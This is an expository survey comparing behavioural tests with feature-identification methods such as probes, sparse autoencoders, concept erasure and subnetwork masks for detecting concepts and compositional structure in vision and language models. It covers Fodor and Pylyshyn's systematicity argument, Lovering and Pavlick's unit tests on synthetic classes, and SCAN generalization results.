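# Behavioural tests for concepts and compositional structure in language and vision models, compared with feature identification

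## What compositional structure is and two ways to look for it

A neural network has compositional structure if it represents parts, such as "red" and "cube", and combines them by a rule that also works on combinations it has never encountered. Philosophers and psychologists were already debating in the 1980s whether neural networks can have such structure, and the same question now arises for large networks that process language and images. Researchers investigate it in two ways. Some run behavioural tests, in which they change a model's input or internal state in a controlled way and score its output. Others use feature identification, in which they search the numbers inside the network for directions or units, called features, that seem to represent the parts. A model can succeed on one kind of test without succeeding on the other, as an example with a single picture shows.

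### A red cube beside a blue sphere

At a minimum, a vision model given a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere could represent a list of the concepts present (red, blue, cube and sphere). For testing purposes, a concept is any property or category that an experimenter can define and label, such as "red" or "past tense". The list is enough to answer "is there anything red?", but not to distinguish this picture from one of a blue cube beside a red sphere, which gives the same list.

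Telling those two pictures apart requires binding, which means representing which properties belong to the same object. A model can do this without compositional structure. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes. A model could store a hundred separate entries, one per coloured shape, and look up "red cube" as a single item with no parts. It would match colours to shapes perfectly for every pairing it had stored, but it would have no basis for handling any other. A model with ten colours, ten shapes and one rule for applying a colour to a shape needs far fewer entries, and it can handle a green cube the first time it sees one. For that model, "red cube" is a composite concept in the full sense, because simpler concepts define it and the model builds it from them.

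Sentences raise the same problem. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a proposal to represent a thought as a set of features with the roles built in, so that "John loves Mary" becomes John-agent, loves, Mary-patient. This fails when a thought contains two events. The set for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" is also the set for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because no feature specifies whether Mary is loved or hated. (A plain sum of concept vectors provably loses binding in the same way.) Adding more specific features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would distinguish the two, but then, as with the hundred-entry table, the number of primitive features has to grow roughly as fast as the number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there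 have been seconds in the history of the universe.

### Compositionality and the argument from systematicity

Compositionality is a relation between the meaning of a whole and the meanings of its parts. In the definition from Fodor and Pylyshyn that *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes, the content of a complex representation depends only on what its parts mean and how the structure arranges them. For a whole that a construction $R$ builds from parts $A$ and $B$, one can write

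$$\text{meaning}(R(A,B)) = f_R(\text{meaning}(A), \text{meaning}(B)).$$

The rule is reusable in the sense that the function $f_R$ belongs to the construction and stays the same whatever fills the two places. Each word must also contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms break this condition. For example, knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

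The easiest composite concepts are conjunctions. Something is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and a cow. "John loves the girl" is harder, because swapping the two people changes the meaning. A test built on conjunctions can't show whether a model handles order. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) acknowledge this limit in their own unit tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. Each unit test is a small pass-or-fail check for a single property required by the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts.

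Systematicity, by contrast, is a property of abilities. A system is systematic if the ability to handle some combinations of parts brings with it the ability to handle their recombinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where someone could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. If sentences had no parts, native speakers would have gaps like this too, because understanding one sentence would help with the other no more than knowing "rabbit" helps with "tree". Such gaps cannot arise if sentences share parts and a grammar.

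They then apply the same argument to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations behind the two thoughts must share parts. They extend this to animals without language. An animal that could represent a relation but not its reverse could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They are willing to bet that animal minds are not often built that way, though they allow exceptions for stimuli that have special importance to the animal, such as the shape of a predator. They conclude that the mind, at the level where it represents things, is not a connectionist network, meaning a network of simple units that pass weighted signals to one another.

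They accept that a network can implement a symbol system, in the way that silicon implements a word processor. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the debate, presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain why thought is systematic, or explains it by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn take systematicity as given and infer the best explanation for it, though they admit some uncertainty about how systematic and how compositional natural languages really are. But in an artificial network, systematicity has to be measured, and a network that has seen every recombination in training may look systematic without having any rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allow that a network could implement a classical system but, as Lovering and Pavlick note, do not say how anyone would know that it had.

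### Searching activations for features

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, its activation. One can picture this vector as a point in a space that, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, has as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Most feature identification relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give the form that is common in work on sparse autoencoders:

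$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant offset (the bias), each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that direction is present. For the picture of the cube and the sphere, the sum would contain directions for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere", each with its own strength. If a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another a little.

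*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three meanings of "linear". It can mean that a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation, that moving the activation along a direction changes the output, or that the activation as a whole is a sum of directions. Probes rely on the first, steering on the second, and sparse autoencoders on the third.

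Researchers in this area mostly assume the linear representation hypothesis and seldom test it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that a substantial fraction of the papers invoking it do so to justify linear tools. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, while the weak version is very hard to refute because its defender can always reply that a failed case isn't one of the features it covers. They want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and set of inputs, which seems right, since a direction that works for one model, layer or set of inputs may fail for another.

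The formula above also assumes that concepts combine by addition, which complicates the search for compositional structure. On what Bolik and colleagues call the bag-of-features view, the representation of a yellow shovel should keep whatever stood for "shovel" and gain whatever stands for "yellow". But a bag containing red, blue, cube and sphere only lists what is in the picture, without recording which colour goes with which shape. If the model does bind colours to shapes, the binding must be somewhere else, perhaps in extra features for pairs or in separate activations for separate parts of the image.

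**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on activations from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no concept such as "red", a typical probe computes

$$p(\text{red}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + c),$$

where $w$ and $c$ are learned and $\sigma$ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ then serves as a candidate "red" direction. Experimenters keep probes simple on purpose: restricting them to simple functions avoids trivial successes, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, and a powerful enough probe could work the concept out for itself.

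Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that a set of labelled examples doesn't fully determine a concept's meaning. The network may have picked up a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. Similarly, if most of the red things among a probe's examples are cubes, its "red" direction may partly be a "cube" direction, and measuring accuracy on similar examples won't reveal this.

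**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second network, and researchers train it to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. In the notation of Bolik and colleagues, it computes

$$F(x) = \tau(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d F(x) + b_d.$$

The encoder $W_e$ turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths $F(x)$, and the function $\tau$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder $W_d$ then adds up the directions of the remaining features to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A person or another model names each feature by looking at which inputs activate it. Training does not require a feature to match any concept a person would name.

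Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the field uses both "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. Bolik and colleagues call the learned direction a "latent" and keep "feature" for the true concept underneath. It is safest to use "feature" for whatever direction or unit a method has identified, and to leave open whether it matches a concept.

**Ablation and steering.** Once there is a direction $d$ of length one, an experimenter can remove it from an activation or add more of it:

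$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (x \cdot d)\,d, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha d.$$

Ablation removes the activation's component along $d$. Steering moves the activation along $d$ by an amount $\alpha$ that the experimenter chooses. The rest of the network then runs on the changed activation.

### Tests scored on outputs

Some behavioural tests change the input to make a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the property under test. For example, one picture shows a red cube beside a blue sphere, and the other swaps their colours but keeps the positions, sizes and lighting the same. Any difference in the output must then come from the swap. If a model gives both pictures the same caption, the test has found no evidence that it binds colours to shapes, however well it names individual colours and shapes.

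A held-out combination is one that was absent from training although each of its parts was present. For example, a model trained on green spheres and red cubes is shown a green cube. This is the closest that an input test gets to testing systematicity, because a model that had only memorised a table of pairs would have no entry to look up. The test requires knowing what was in the training data. Someone who trains a small network can guarantee that it contained no green cubes. This is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the web, and Barez and colleagues describe the related problem of benchmark questions leaking into training sets as increasingly difficult to prevent.

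Other behavioural tests keep the input fixed and change the internal state. For example, the experimenter ablates the "red" direction while the model processes the same picture, and checks whether it stops outputting "red" but still outputs "cube". The direction usually comes from a probe or an SAE, so these tests depend on feature identification. Many writers would not call them behavioural. Barez and colleagues count ablation and steering as mechanistic evidence, and use "behavioural" only for studies of inputs and outputs. For comparing behavioural tests with feature identification, it is more useful to call a test behavioural if its score comes from the model's output, whether the experimenter changed the input or the internal state.

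Experiments that change a model's activations need controls, because damaging an activation almost anywhere can make the model worse. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one control, which is to remove the same number of random directions and compare the harm. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes two further criteria from earlier work. An ablation should be complete, removing every trace of the target property, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. Completeness is harder to confirm, because a method that removes only linear information leaves behind anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

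### Present, used, and used by a general rule

With these tools one can make claims of quite different strength about "red" in the model that looked at the cube and the sphere.

The weakest claim is that the information is present. Lee and colleagues make this precise as a condition on a linear readout. For a stated model, layer and set of inputs, there must be some $W$ and $c$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Wx + c,\; y)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

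which says that a linear map from the activation $x$ predicts the label $y$ with an average error $\ell$ no larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A successful probe establishes this much. It says nothing about what the rest of the network does with the information. The later layers may ignore it, in the way that a photograph records the weather whether or not anyone looks at the sky.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. To support this claim, an experiment must show that changing the representation changes the output in the matching way. For example, if researchers replace the model's "red" direction with a "green" one, the model should report a green cube. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating probes mainly as evidence that information is present and interventions mainly as evidence that the model uses it.

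Even evidence that the model uses a direction does not show that it has compositional structure. The model could keep one direction for red on cubes and another for red on spheres. If the probe's examples were all cubes, the experimenter would have found only the direction for cubes. Ablating it would change what the model reports about red cubes, just as ablating a general direction for red would, so the model could still be using the hundred-entry table.

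To claim that the model uses "red" by a general rule, we need evidence that "red" plays the same role in different combinations. A "red" direction found on cubes should also work on spheres, and removing it should not affect how the model represents "cube". Adding "green" to a cube should produce a green cube even if the training data contained none, and when there are two objects, the change should affect only the intended one. No finite set of these checks can prove that the model has a rule, but each one it passes makes a lookup table of memorised combinations a worse explanation. Finding a rule for combining colours with shapes may also be weak evidence that the model can distinguish "the cube is left of the sphere" from "the sphere is left of the cube".

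Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. A linear probe may miss a concept that the network encodes non-linearly. An ablation that has no effect may have been incomplete. A wrong answer about a green cube may come from poor perception rather than a missing rule. Lovering and Pavlick remark that someone can mistake a cat for a skunk and still have the concept of a cat.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a model's internals one has to examine. Lovering and Pavlick hold that the question is what a system does and why, so a network that passes the right tests has implemented something equivalent to a symbolic system for the purpose at hand, however it stores its vectors. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can produce identical outputs through very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. The positions are closer than they seem,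 since three of the four unit tests that Lovering and Pavlick propose change the internal state while holding the input fixed. Researchers still disagree about whether passing such tests is enough, or whether someone must also find the parts and the rule that combines them.

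## Unit tests derived from a theory of concepts

Lovering and Pavlick took their tests from a list of requirements in Jerry Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*. They ask whether a network that learns to name simple pictures meets those requirements. They chose Fodor's theory because it requires symbols that combine by rules, which critics say neural networks lack, but they do not claim that he was right about human concepts.

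### From five conditions to four tests

Fodor puts five conditions on concepts, which became four tests:

- Concepts function as mental causes and effects. This became the test `is_causal`.
- Concepts apply to things in the world, and they are public, meaning that two people who share a concept have tokens of the same type. Lovering and Pavlick merged these two conditions into `is_grounded`.
- Concepts are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a complex representation inherits its content from its constituents. This condition became two tests, `is_token_of_type` and `is_modular`, and the authors left some aspects of it to later work.
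- People learn quite a lot of their concepts. This has no test, because hardly anyone disputes that modern networks learn.

The tests differ in what the experimenter changes and in where the score comes from.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| `is_grounded` | changes one property of the picture | the word the system outputs |
| `is_token_of_type` | reads the activation | a probe |
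| `is_modular` | ablates one property from the activation | probes |
| `is_causal` | ablates one property from the activation | the word the system outputs |

Only `is_grounded` uses inputs and outputs alone. The causal test is also behavioural, since its score comes from the system's output, but it needs an ablation. The other two are closer to feature identification. The paper describes every test except `is_grounded` as an intervention on the network's internal state, though `is_token_of_type` only reads that state.

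The authors call the tests necessary but not sufficient. The tests are limited to conjunctions, and they cannot check everything that Fodor means by "mental". Someone who thinks "if it were raining" uses the concept of rain when there is no rain to see, whereas the networks in the study are always given an image.

### Eighteen made-up words

The pictures are synthetic, which guarantees that the classes have parts. Each picture has one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (smooth or fuzzy). These eight atomic concepts give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with a nonsense name and 1,000 training images. For example, a "dax" is oval, horizontal and smooth. Changing the ovals to rectangles makes it a "blick", and changing the layout makes it a "slup" or a "surp".

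Four functions make up the system. `encode` turns a picture into an activation, and `predict` turns the activation into one of the 18 words. `has_concept` takes an activation and a concept such as "oval" and returns true or false. `ablate` takes the same two inputs and returns an activation with the concept removed. For a picture $x$ of a dax, a system that passes should satisfy

$$\texttt{predict}(\texttt{encode}(x)) = \text{"dax"}, \qquad \texttt{has\_concept}(\texttt{encode}(x), \text{"oval"}) = \text{true}.$$

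Lovering and Pavlick tried five versions of `encode`. For three of them, they used pretrained networks without changing them. One was a residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The other two were a residual network and a vision transformer from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They trained the remaining two versions, a residual network and a small four-layer convolutional network, from random weights on the 18 classes.

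For both `predict` and `has_concept`, the experimenters trained linear classifiers on the output of `encode`. The "behaviour" of a pretrained encoder in this study is therefore the behaviour of the encoder together with these classifiers. The tests also apply to the whole system, so the same encoder could fail with one version of `ablate` and pass with another.

Their version of `ablate` is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. In the simplest case, with two layouts to tell apart, it works as follows:

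1. Train a linear classifier to read the layout from activations $z$, and call its weight vector, scaled to length one, $w_1$.
2. Ablate that direction to get new activations $z_1$. The classifier now gives the same answer for every picture.
3. Train a new classifier on $z_1$, remove its direction $w_2$, and continue until no new classifier does better than chance.

The main results use only the first round, which removes the most salient direction.

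### Grounding

`is_grounded` requires the label to depend on the properties that define a word and on nothing else in the picture. Lovering and Pavlick sampled 1,000 arrangements of positions and sizes and drew each in all 18 versions, so a dax and its matching blick cover the same area with the same spacing and differ only in shape. The systems labelled about 98% of these pictures correctly.

That left little room to compare encoders, so the authors added a second dataset with colour as a confound. Most training pictures in each class share a colour specific to that class, but this link doesn't hold in the test pictures. When 99% of each class's training pictures had its colour, the pretrained encoders still reached about 75% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Even when colour predicted the class perfectly in training, they classified by shape rather than colour about half the time.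 Encoders trained from scratch did worse, and the authors infer that pretraining gives a network a bias towards shape.

They do not count the drop in accuracy as evidence against symbols. A Naive Bayes classifier represents its categories explicitly and would also lean towards "dax" for a red picture after such training. This seems right, but it limits what we can learn from the test. If failures are compatible with symbolic concepts, and a table of 18 memorised classes could produce the successes, then `is_grounded` alone provides rather little evidence about structure.

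The human study supports the same caution, because it shows that someone can score poorly on grounding when they have trouble seeing the differences between pictures. In the study, 150 people recruited on Mechanical Turk saw three examples of each class and gave 1,500 labels for new pictures. The majority label matched the intended one 63% of the time. People's mistakes were systematic. For example, they often confused "gix" with "gip" because the smooth and fuzzy edges are hard to tell apart. Their scores can't be compared fairly with the networks' scores, since the networks had a thousand examples per class.

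### Finding the parts and removing them

The `is_token_of_type` test requires the representation of "horizontal" in a dax to be the same type of thing as the representation of "horizontal" in a blick. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that reasoning depends on this. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" together imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "rabbits" is the same symbol in both sentences.

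To test it, Lovering and Pavlick trained a layout probe on dax, slup and surp, which are all oval and smooth and differ only in layout. They call such a set a slice. They tested the probe on unseen classes such as blick, where the shapes are rectangles. Probes trained on one slice were around 75% accurate on unseen classes, compared with chance accuracy of 33% for layout or shape and 50% for stroke. Probes trained on all the slices but one did better, and accuracy on the classes used in training was above 99% in both settings.

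The probe does better with more slices, which shows that a direction for "horizontal" works across shapes. The weaker result with one slice shows how easily a probe finds a different direction that partly depends on the shapes being ovals. The authors treat the gap between these results as a question about how much data a learner needs, which Fodor's theory does not cover.

`is_modular` requires that "horizontal" can be removed from a dax, leaving "oval" and "smooth" in place and an empty slot for the layout. In practice, the authors removed the whole layout dimension. A system passes if the layout probe then does no better than chance while the shape and stroke probes stay above 75%, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. All five encoders largely passed. With one slice, the results varied more, and removing the layout sometimes also damaged the shape. If "oval" can't be fully separated from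 "vertical", it is hard to explain how it could combine with any number of other layouts.

In one case, the CLIP transformer with many slices, the layout probe fell far below chance after the ablation. The test counts this as a pass, but a probe that picks the wrong layout more often than chance is probably still responding to something about layout.

### The test that every system failed

`is_causal` uses the same ablation but checks the word that `predict` outputs. With layout removed, `predict` should still distinguish a dax from a blick, because they differ in shape. But it should be unable to choose between "dax", "slup" and "surp", so its accuracy on layout should fall to one third.

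This did not happen for any encoder. Accuracy on the removed property stayed far above chance, with one slice or many, and on both seen and unseen classes. Running more rounds of INLP also failed, because it lowered accuracy for all the properties, including those it was meant to keep.

So the layout probe lost the layout but `predict` did not, and `predict` must have been using something that the probe did not. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the network might represent the whole as a symbol of its own, alongside the parts, and that `predict` reads the whole directly. A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose that, besides any shared "horizontal" direction, the activation has two coordinates that encode shape and layout jointly:

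| | horizontal | vertical |
|---|---|---|
| oval | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| rectangle | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The two horizontal points average to (0, 0), and so do the two vertical points, so no linear probe can read the layout from these coordinates. But a linear classifier with one output per class can identify all four combinations perfectly by checking which of the four points is closest. An experimenter could erase the shared "horizontal" direction completely without changing the output of `predict`. If a network worked like this, the failure on `is_causal` would be real evidence against compositional structure in Fodor's sense, unless the parts helped to produce the joint code in an earlier layer.

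The other explanation is that the ablation was too weak. Let $\delta$ be the shift in the average activation between horizontal and vertical pictures, and $w$ the direction that the first round of INLP removes. What remains of the shift has length

$$\|\delta - (\delta \cdot w)\,w\| = \|\delta\| \sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. A classifier can work well without pointing along $\delta$. If the angle is 60 degrees, 87% of the shift survives, and another linear classifier may have no trouble reading the layout from it. On this explanation the network could be using exactly the parts that Fodor wants, and the experimenters failed to remove them.

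### Following the parts through the layers

A network could also compute the whole from its parts in stages. "Oval" and "horizontal" might appear in early layers and combine into "dax" by the last one. Removing a part from the final output would then come too late to affect "dax". Lovering and Pavlick tested two predictions of this idea.

If a model builds its representation of a whole from its representations of the parts, a layer that doesn't separate ovals from rectangles shouldn't separate daxes from blicks either. The authors trained probes for the parts at each layer, combined their answers into a predicted word, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained to predict the class directly from the same layer. For example, if the three part probes were right 90%, 80% and 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the combined prediction would be right about 65% of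 the time. The direct classifier was usually about as accurate as the combined prediction, though often slightly better, especially for encoders trained from scratch. Composite classes also became recognisable only after their parts did.

The second prediction is that if the probes mistake the ovals in a particular dax for rectangles, the direct classifier should call that picture a blick. Agreement between the probes and the classifier, measured by normalised mutual information (which runs from 0 to 1), was low in most encoders until the final layer, with the CLIP transformer as a possible exception. The probes and the classifier made similar numbers of mistakes, but on different pictures.

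The paper calls this inconclusive because agreement can be low even if the probe and the classifier depend on the same representation. If a layer carries no usable information about shape, both have to guess, and independent guesses often disagree. The high agreement in the final layer is no more informative, because both are nearly always right there and therefore nearly always give the same answer. An intervention would settle the matter by changing "oval" to "rectangle" in an early layer and testing whether this changes "dax" to "blick" in later layers.

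In her lecture slides *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, Pavlick presents the same results a little more hopefully. She marks the first three tests with a tick and causality with a warning sign, and concludes that the parts "might be causally implicated" in the whole.

### Better ways to remove a concept

Later work on language models makes the weak-ablation explanation more plausible. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared INLP with other methods on the language model BERT. BERT had to choose "locks" or "lock" after a phrase such as "the boy with the keys", and the interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject. The researchers used separately trained probes to score completeness, where 1 means that the intervention did all it was meant to do. At its best setting in BERT's last layer, INLP scored about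 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push the activation to the opposite value instead of removing the information, scored 1.00. BERT normally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, but with AlterRep it chose the wrong one almost every time at most settings.

This resembles the dax study, where the removal also left much of the information behind. But part of the low score may come from the measurement. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject with its number "nullified", so INLP produces activations unlike any in their probes' training data. Swapping singular for plural has a clear counterpart in real sentences. *LIBERTy* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It uses erasure only on a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent, and calls erasure ill-defined for properties such as gender or occupation. Erasure seems ill-defined for the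 layout of a dax too, since every picture has some layout. A causal test that swapped "horizontal" for "vertical" and checked for "slup" or "surp" would avoid the problem.

Interventions could also miss the causal role of information that a model encodes in more than one place. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) reports that language models encode syntax redundantly in this way. It adds a dropout layer before the probe to randomly zero parts of the activation during training, so that the probe can't rely on a single copy. Interventions with these probes showed that question-answering models used syntactic information, which interventions with standard probes did not show.

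Running INLP for longer is not a good fix, because a stronger intervention can do more collateral damage. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that it then becomes hard to tell whether the output changed because of the target concept or the damage. This fits what happened to the dax systems after extra rounds.

LEACE, a newer method, computes the erasure directly from a formula. It changes the activation as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, so none of the shift $\delta$ above remains. LEACE would help separate the two explanations of the causal failure. If accuracy on layout fell to chance after LEACE, that would mean the original ablation was too weak. If accuracy stayed high, `predict` must be using some joint code for layout like the one in the toy example.

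Researchers have mostly applied LEACE to language models. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erases negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT at each layer and compares the effect with erasing a random direction of matching size. Erasing negation at layer 11 shrank the distances between minimal pairs by about a tenth, while erasing the random direction barely changed them. The erasures passed 8 of 11 checks that they affected only the intended concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests whether models need syntactic structure to handle new combinations. It applies LEACE to every layer in turn, so that later layers cannot recover the concept from an untouched earlier one.

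### Looking for subnetworks that compute the parts

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether some subset of a network's weights computes one part of a task and not the other, without using concept directions.

One of their tasks shows four images, each with two shapes. In three of the images one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick the image that breaks the rule. It could do this by checking "inside" and "contact" separately and combining the answers, or by comparing each image with a stored template of the whole. After training a network on the task, they froze its weights $\theta$ and learned a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, so that the subnetwork $\theta \odot m$ could judge "inside" alone with as few weights as possible. They then scored two versions of the network on two kinds of question:

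- The subnetwork should do well when the odd image fails on "inside", and badly when it fails only on "contact".
- The full network without those weights should show the opposite pattern.

A network that had learned only a template should show no difference on either.

Most of the results suggested that the networks use separate parts for separate subtasks. Lepori and colleagues tested two residual networks on combinations of "inside", "contact" and "number", and a small BERT on grammatical agreement. They found the expected pattern throughout, though often imperfectly. They excluded the vision transformer because it did not learn the tasks well enough. In a residual network trained on number and contact, the weights for "contact" formed a compact subnetwork, while those for "number" seemed to be widely spread. Pretraining made the subnetworks more consistent in language but not in vision.

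Because the mask is trained, it might create a subnetwork that the original network never used as a unit. The study controlled for this by repeating the procedure on randomly initialised networks. Three of the results, including the one for number, were no better than those from random networks. The other results passed this control. The ablations are the most convincing evidence, because they show that the full network can lose one skill and keep the other.

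This result is more positive than the causal result on daxes, but the two are compatible. A network might compute "inside" with a dedicated set of weights and still have a final activation in which the parts are hard to separate. *Break It Down* does not test whether the network reuses the "inside" subnetwork in other tasks, and it leaves open how this kind of structure relates to success on new combinations.

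### Number in vision models

Number is a harder case than shape or layout, because three dots, three raised fingers and a handwritten "3" look almost nothing alike. It is also easy to confuse with other properties, since more objects usually cover more area. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) controls for this with sets of pictures showing one to nine items. Some sets keep the total black area the same for every number, and others keep the total circumference the same.

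Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, ask a question very like `is_token_of_type`. They took 46 vision encoders and ten kinds of change, such as two to three, clean to dirty and young to old. For each kind of picture $S$ (dots, fingers, digits or rendered spheres, in the case of number), they paired each image of two with the most similar available image of three and averaged the differences between their activations to get a direction $\hat{v}_S$. They then measured how well the differences $\Delta$ in another kind of picture $S'$ line up with it:

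$$\text{DC}(S, S') = \text{average over pairs in } S' \text{ of } \cos(\Delta, \hat{v}_S).$$

The direction from two to three beat a random baseline in every test within a single kind of picture, but in only 46.9% of tests across kinds. Over all ten changes, the figures were 99.1% within a kind and 52.2% across kinds. Many encoders therefore have one direction for "one more dot" and another for "one more finger". The same concern applies to the one-slice probes, but here the difference is in the encoder's own geometry, not just in what a probe happened to find.

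Encoders varied a good deal in how consistently they shared the number direction across kinds of picture. A transformer trained on labelled photographs failed to share it in 8 of 12 comparisons, while a CLIP model shared it in all of them. Even for CLIP the sharing was partial, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds of picture and 0.51 to 0.74 within them. Encoders with stronger directions within each kind of picture also tended to share them more. Sonthalia and colleagues matched their pairs only approximately. They also did not ablate anything, so the study does not show whether later computations use these directions.

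*NumerosityVLM* (2026) comes closer to linking representations to behaviour. It probes models that answer questions about images, using 10,800 controlled pictures, and finds number information early in the image encoder. Differences in how well the models count arise mainly later, when they turn this information into words. The paper describes its probing evidence as correlational and leaves interventions to future work. None of these number studies repeats the causal test, so the main gap in the dax results remains.

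### What a system does, or how it does it

Lovering and Pavlick follow the vision scientist David Marr in focusing on what a system does and why, which he called the computational level. Marr (1982) distinguished this level from the algorithmic level, which covers the representations and procedures a system uses, and from the physical machinery that carries them out. A cash register and a person adding up a bill with a pencil do the same thing at the computational level.

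The best-known objection to judging a system by its behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply. It would talk as well as a person but have no intelligence. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

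Nobody could build Block's machine, because the table would be too big, and defenders of behavioural tests often rely on this point. That defence doesn't work for daxes, where the table needs only 18 entries. A system that recognised each class as an unanalysed whole could pass `is_grounded` perfectly. It should fail `is_token_of_type`, though, because a probe trained on the codes for dax, slup and surp would have no basis for a prediction about a blick. It would also fail `is_modular`, since it has no separate layout to remove.

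The unit tests meet Block's objection fairly well, but they do so by examining the system's internals. The specification requires `has_concept` and `ablate` to work on intermediate representations, which Marr would place at the algorithmic level. If only the output label for each picture mattered, 98% accuracy would settle the question and failing `is_causal` would be irrelevant. The paper clearly treats that failure as relevant. Its position makes most sense if "what a system does" includes what it would do after someone changed its internal state, and on that reading it is much closer to Block's position than the appeal to Marr suggests.

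*Break It Down*, which Pavlick also co-wrote, sides more openly with Block. Lepori and colleagues argue that the leading definitions of compositionality concern a system's representations, not its behaviour, and that a compositional system can fail behavioural tests while a non-compositional one passes. A system with separate representations of colour and shape might still call a blue circle red if it is biased strongly enough towards red. Pavlick says in her slides that success on new combinations is neither necessary nor sufficient for compositionality. A network might handle a new combination because the combination lies between familiar examples in activation space, which does not require its representation to have parts.

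In more recent work from the same group, *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) study, at the algorithmic level, how a language model works out what four example words have in common, such as being sports. They propose that the model averages the words' representations and then applies one fixed linear map that strengthens the features that are usually useful for comparing things. To test this, they predicted how the examples change the model's activations. A linear map that could stretch some directions more than others predicted these changes much better than one that could only rotate them, and at least as well as a flexible nonlinear network. In principle, all three accounts could lead to the same answers about which words are sports, so scoring the answers alone could not have distinguished them.

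## Tests on new combinations and inferences in language models

Most behavioural tests of language models change only the input and do not directly alter the internal state. The best-known ones use combinations of familiar words that were held out of training.

### SCAN and the missing verb

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the network must output LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the jump, and "thrice" repeats the walk three times. The rules are reusable in the sense defined earlier. For example, "twice" does the same thing to any command $x$ that it can attach to:

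$$\text{actions}(x \text{ twice}) = \text{actions}(x)\;\text{actions}(x).$$

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from random starting weights. These networks read a command one word at a time. The researchers controlled all the training data, so they could withhold any part of it.

| What training left out | Best accuracy on what was left out |
|---|---|
| a random 20% of the commands | 99.8% |
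| every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split is easy because the pieces of each test command occur many times in training. The "jump" split comes closest to a test of systematicity. The network is trained on "jump" on its own, along with "run", "run twice" and many longer commands for the other verbs, and almost always fails when tested on "jump twice".

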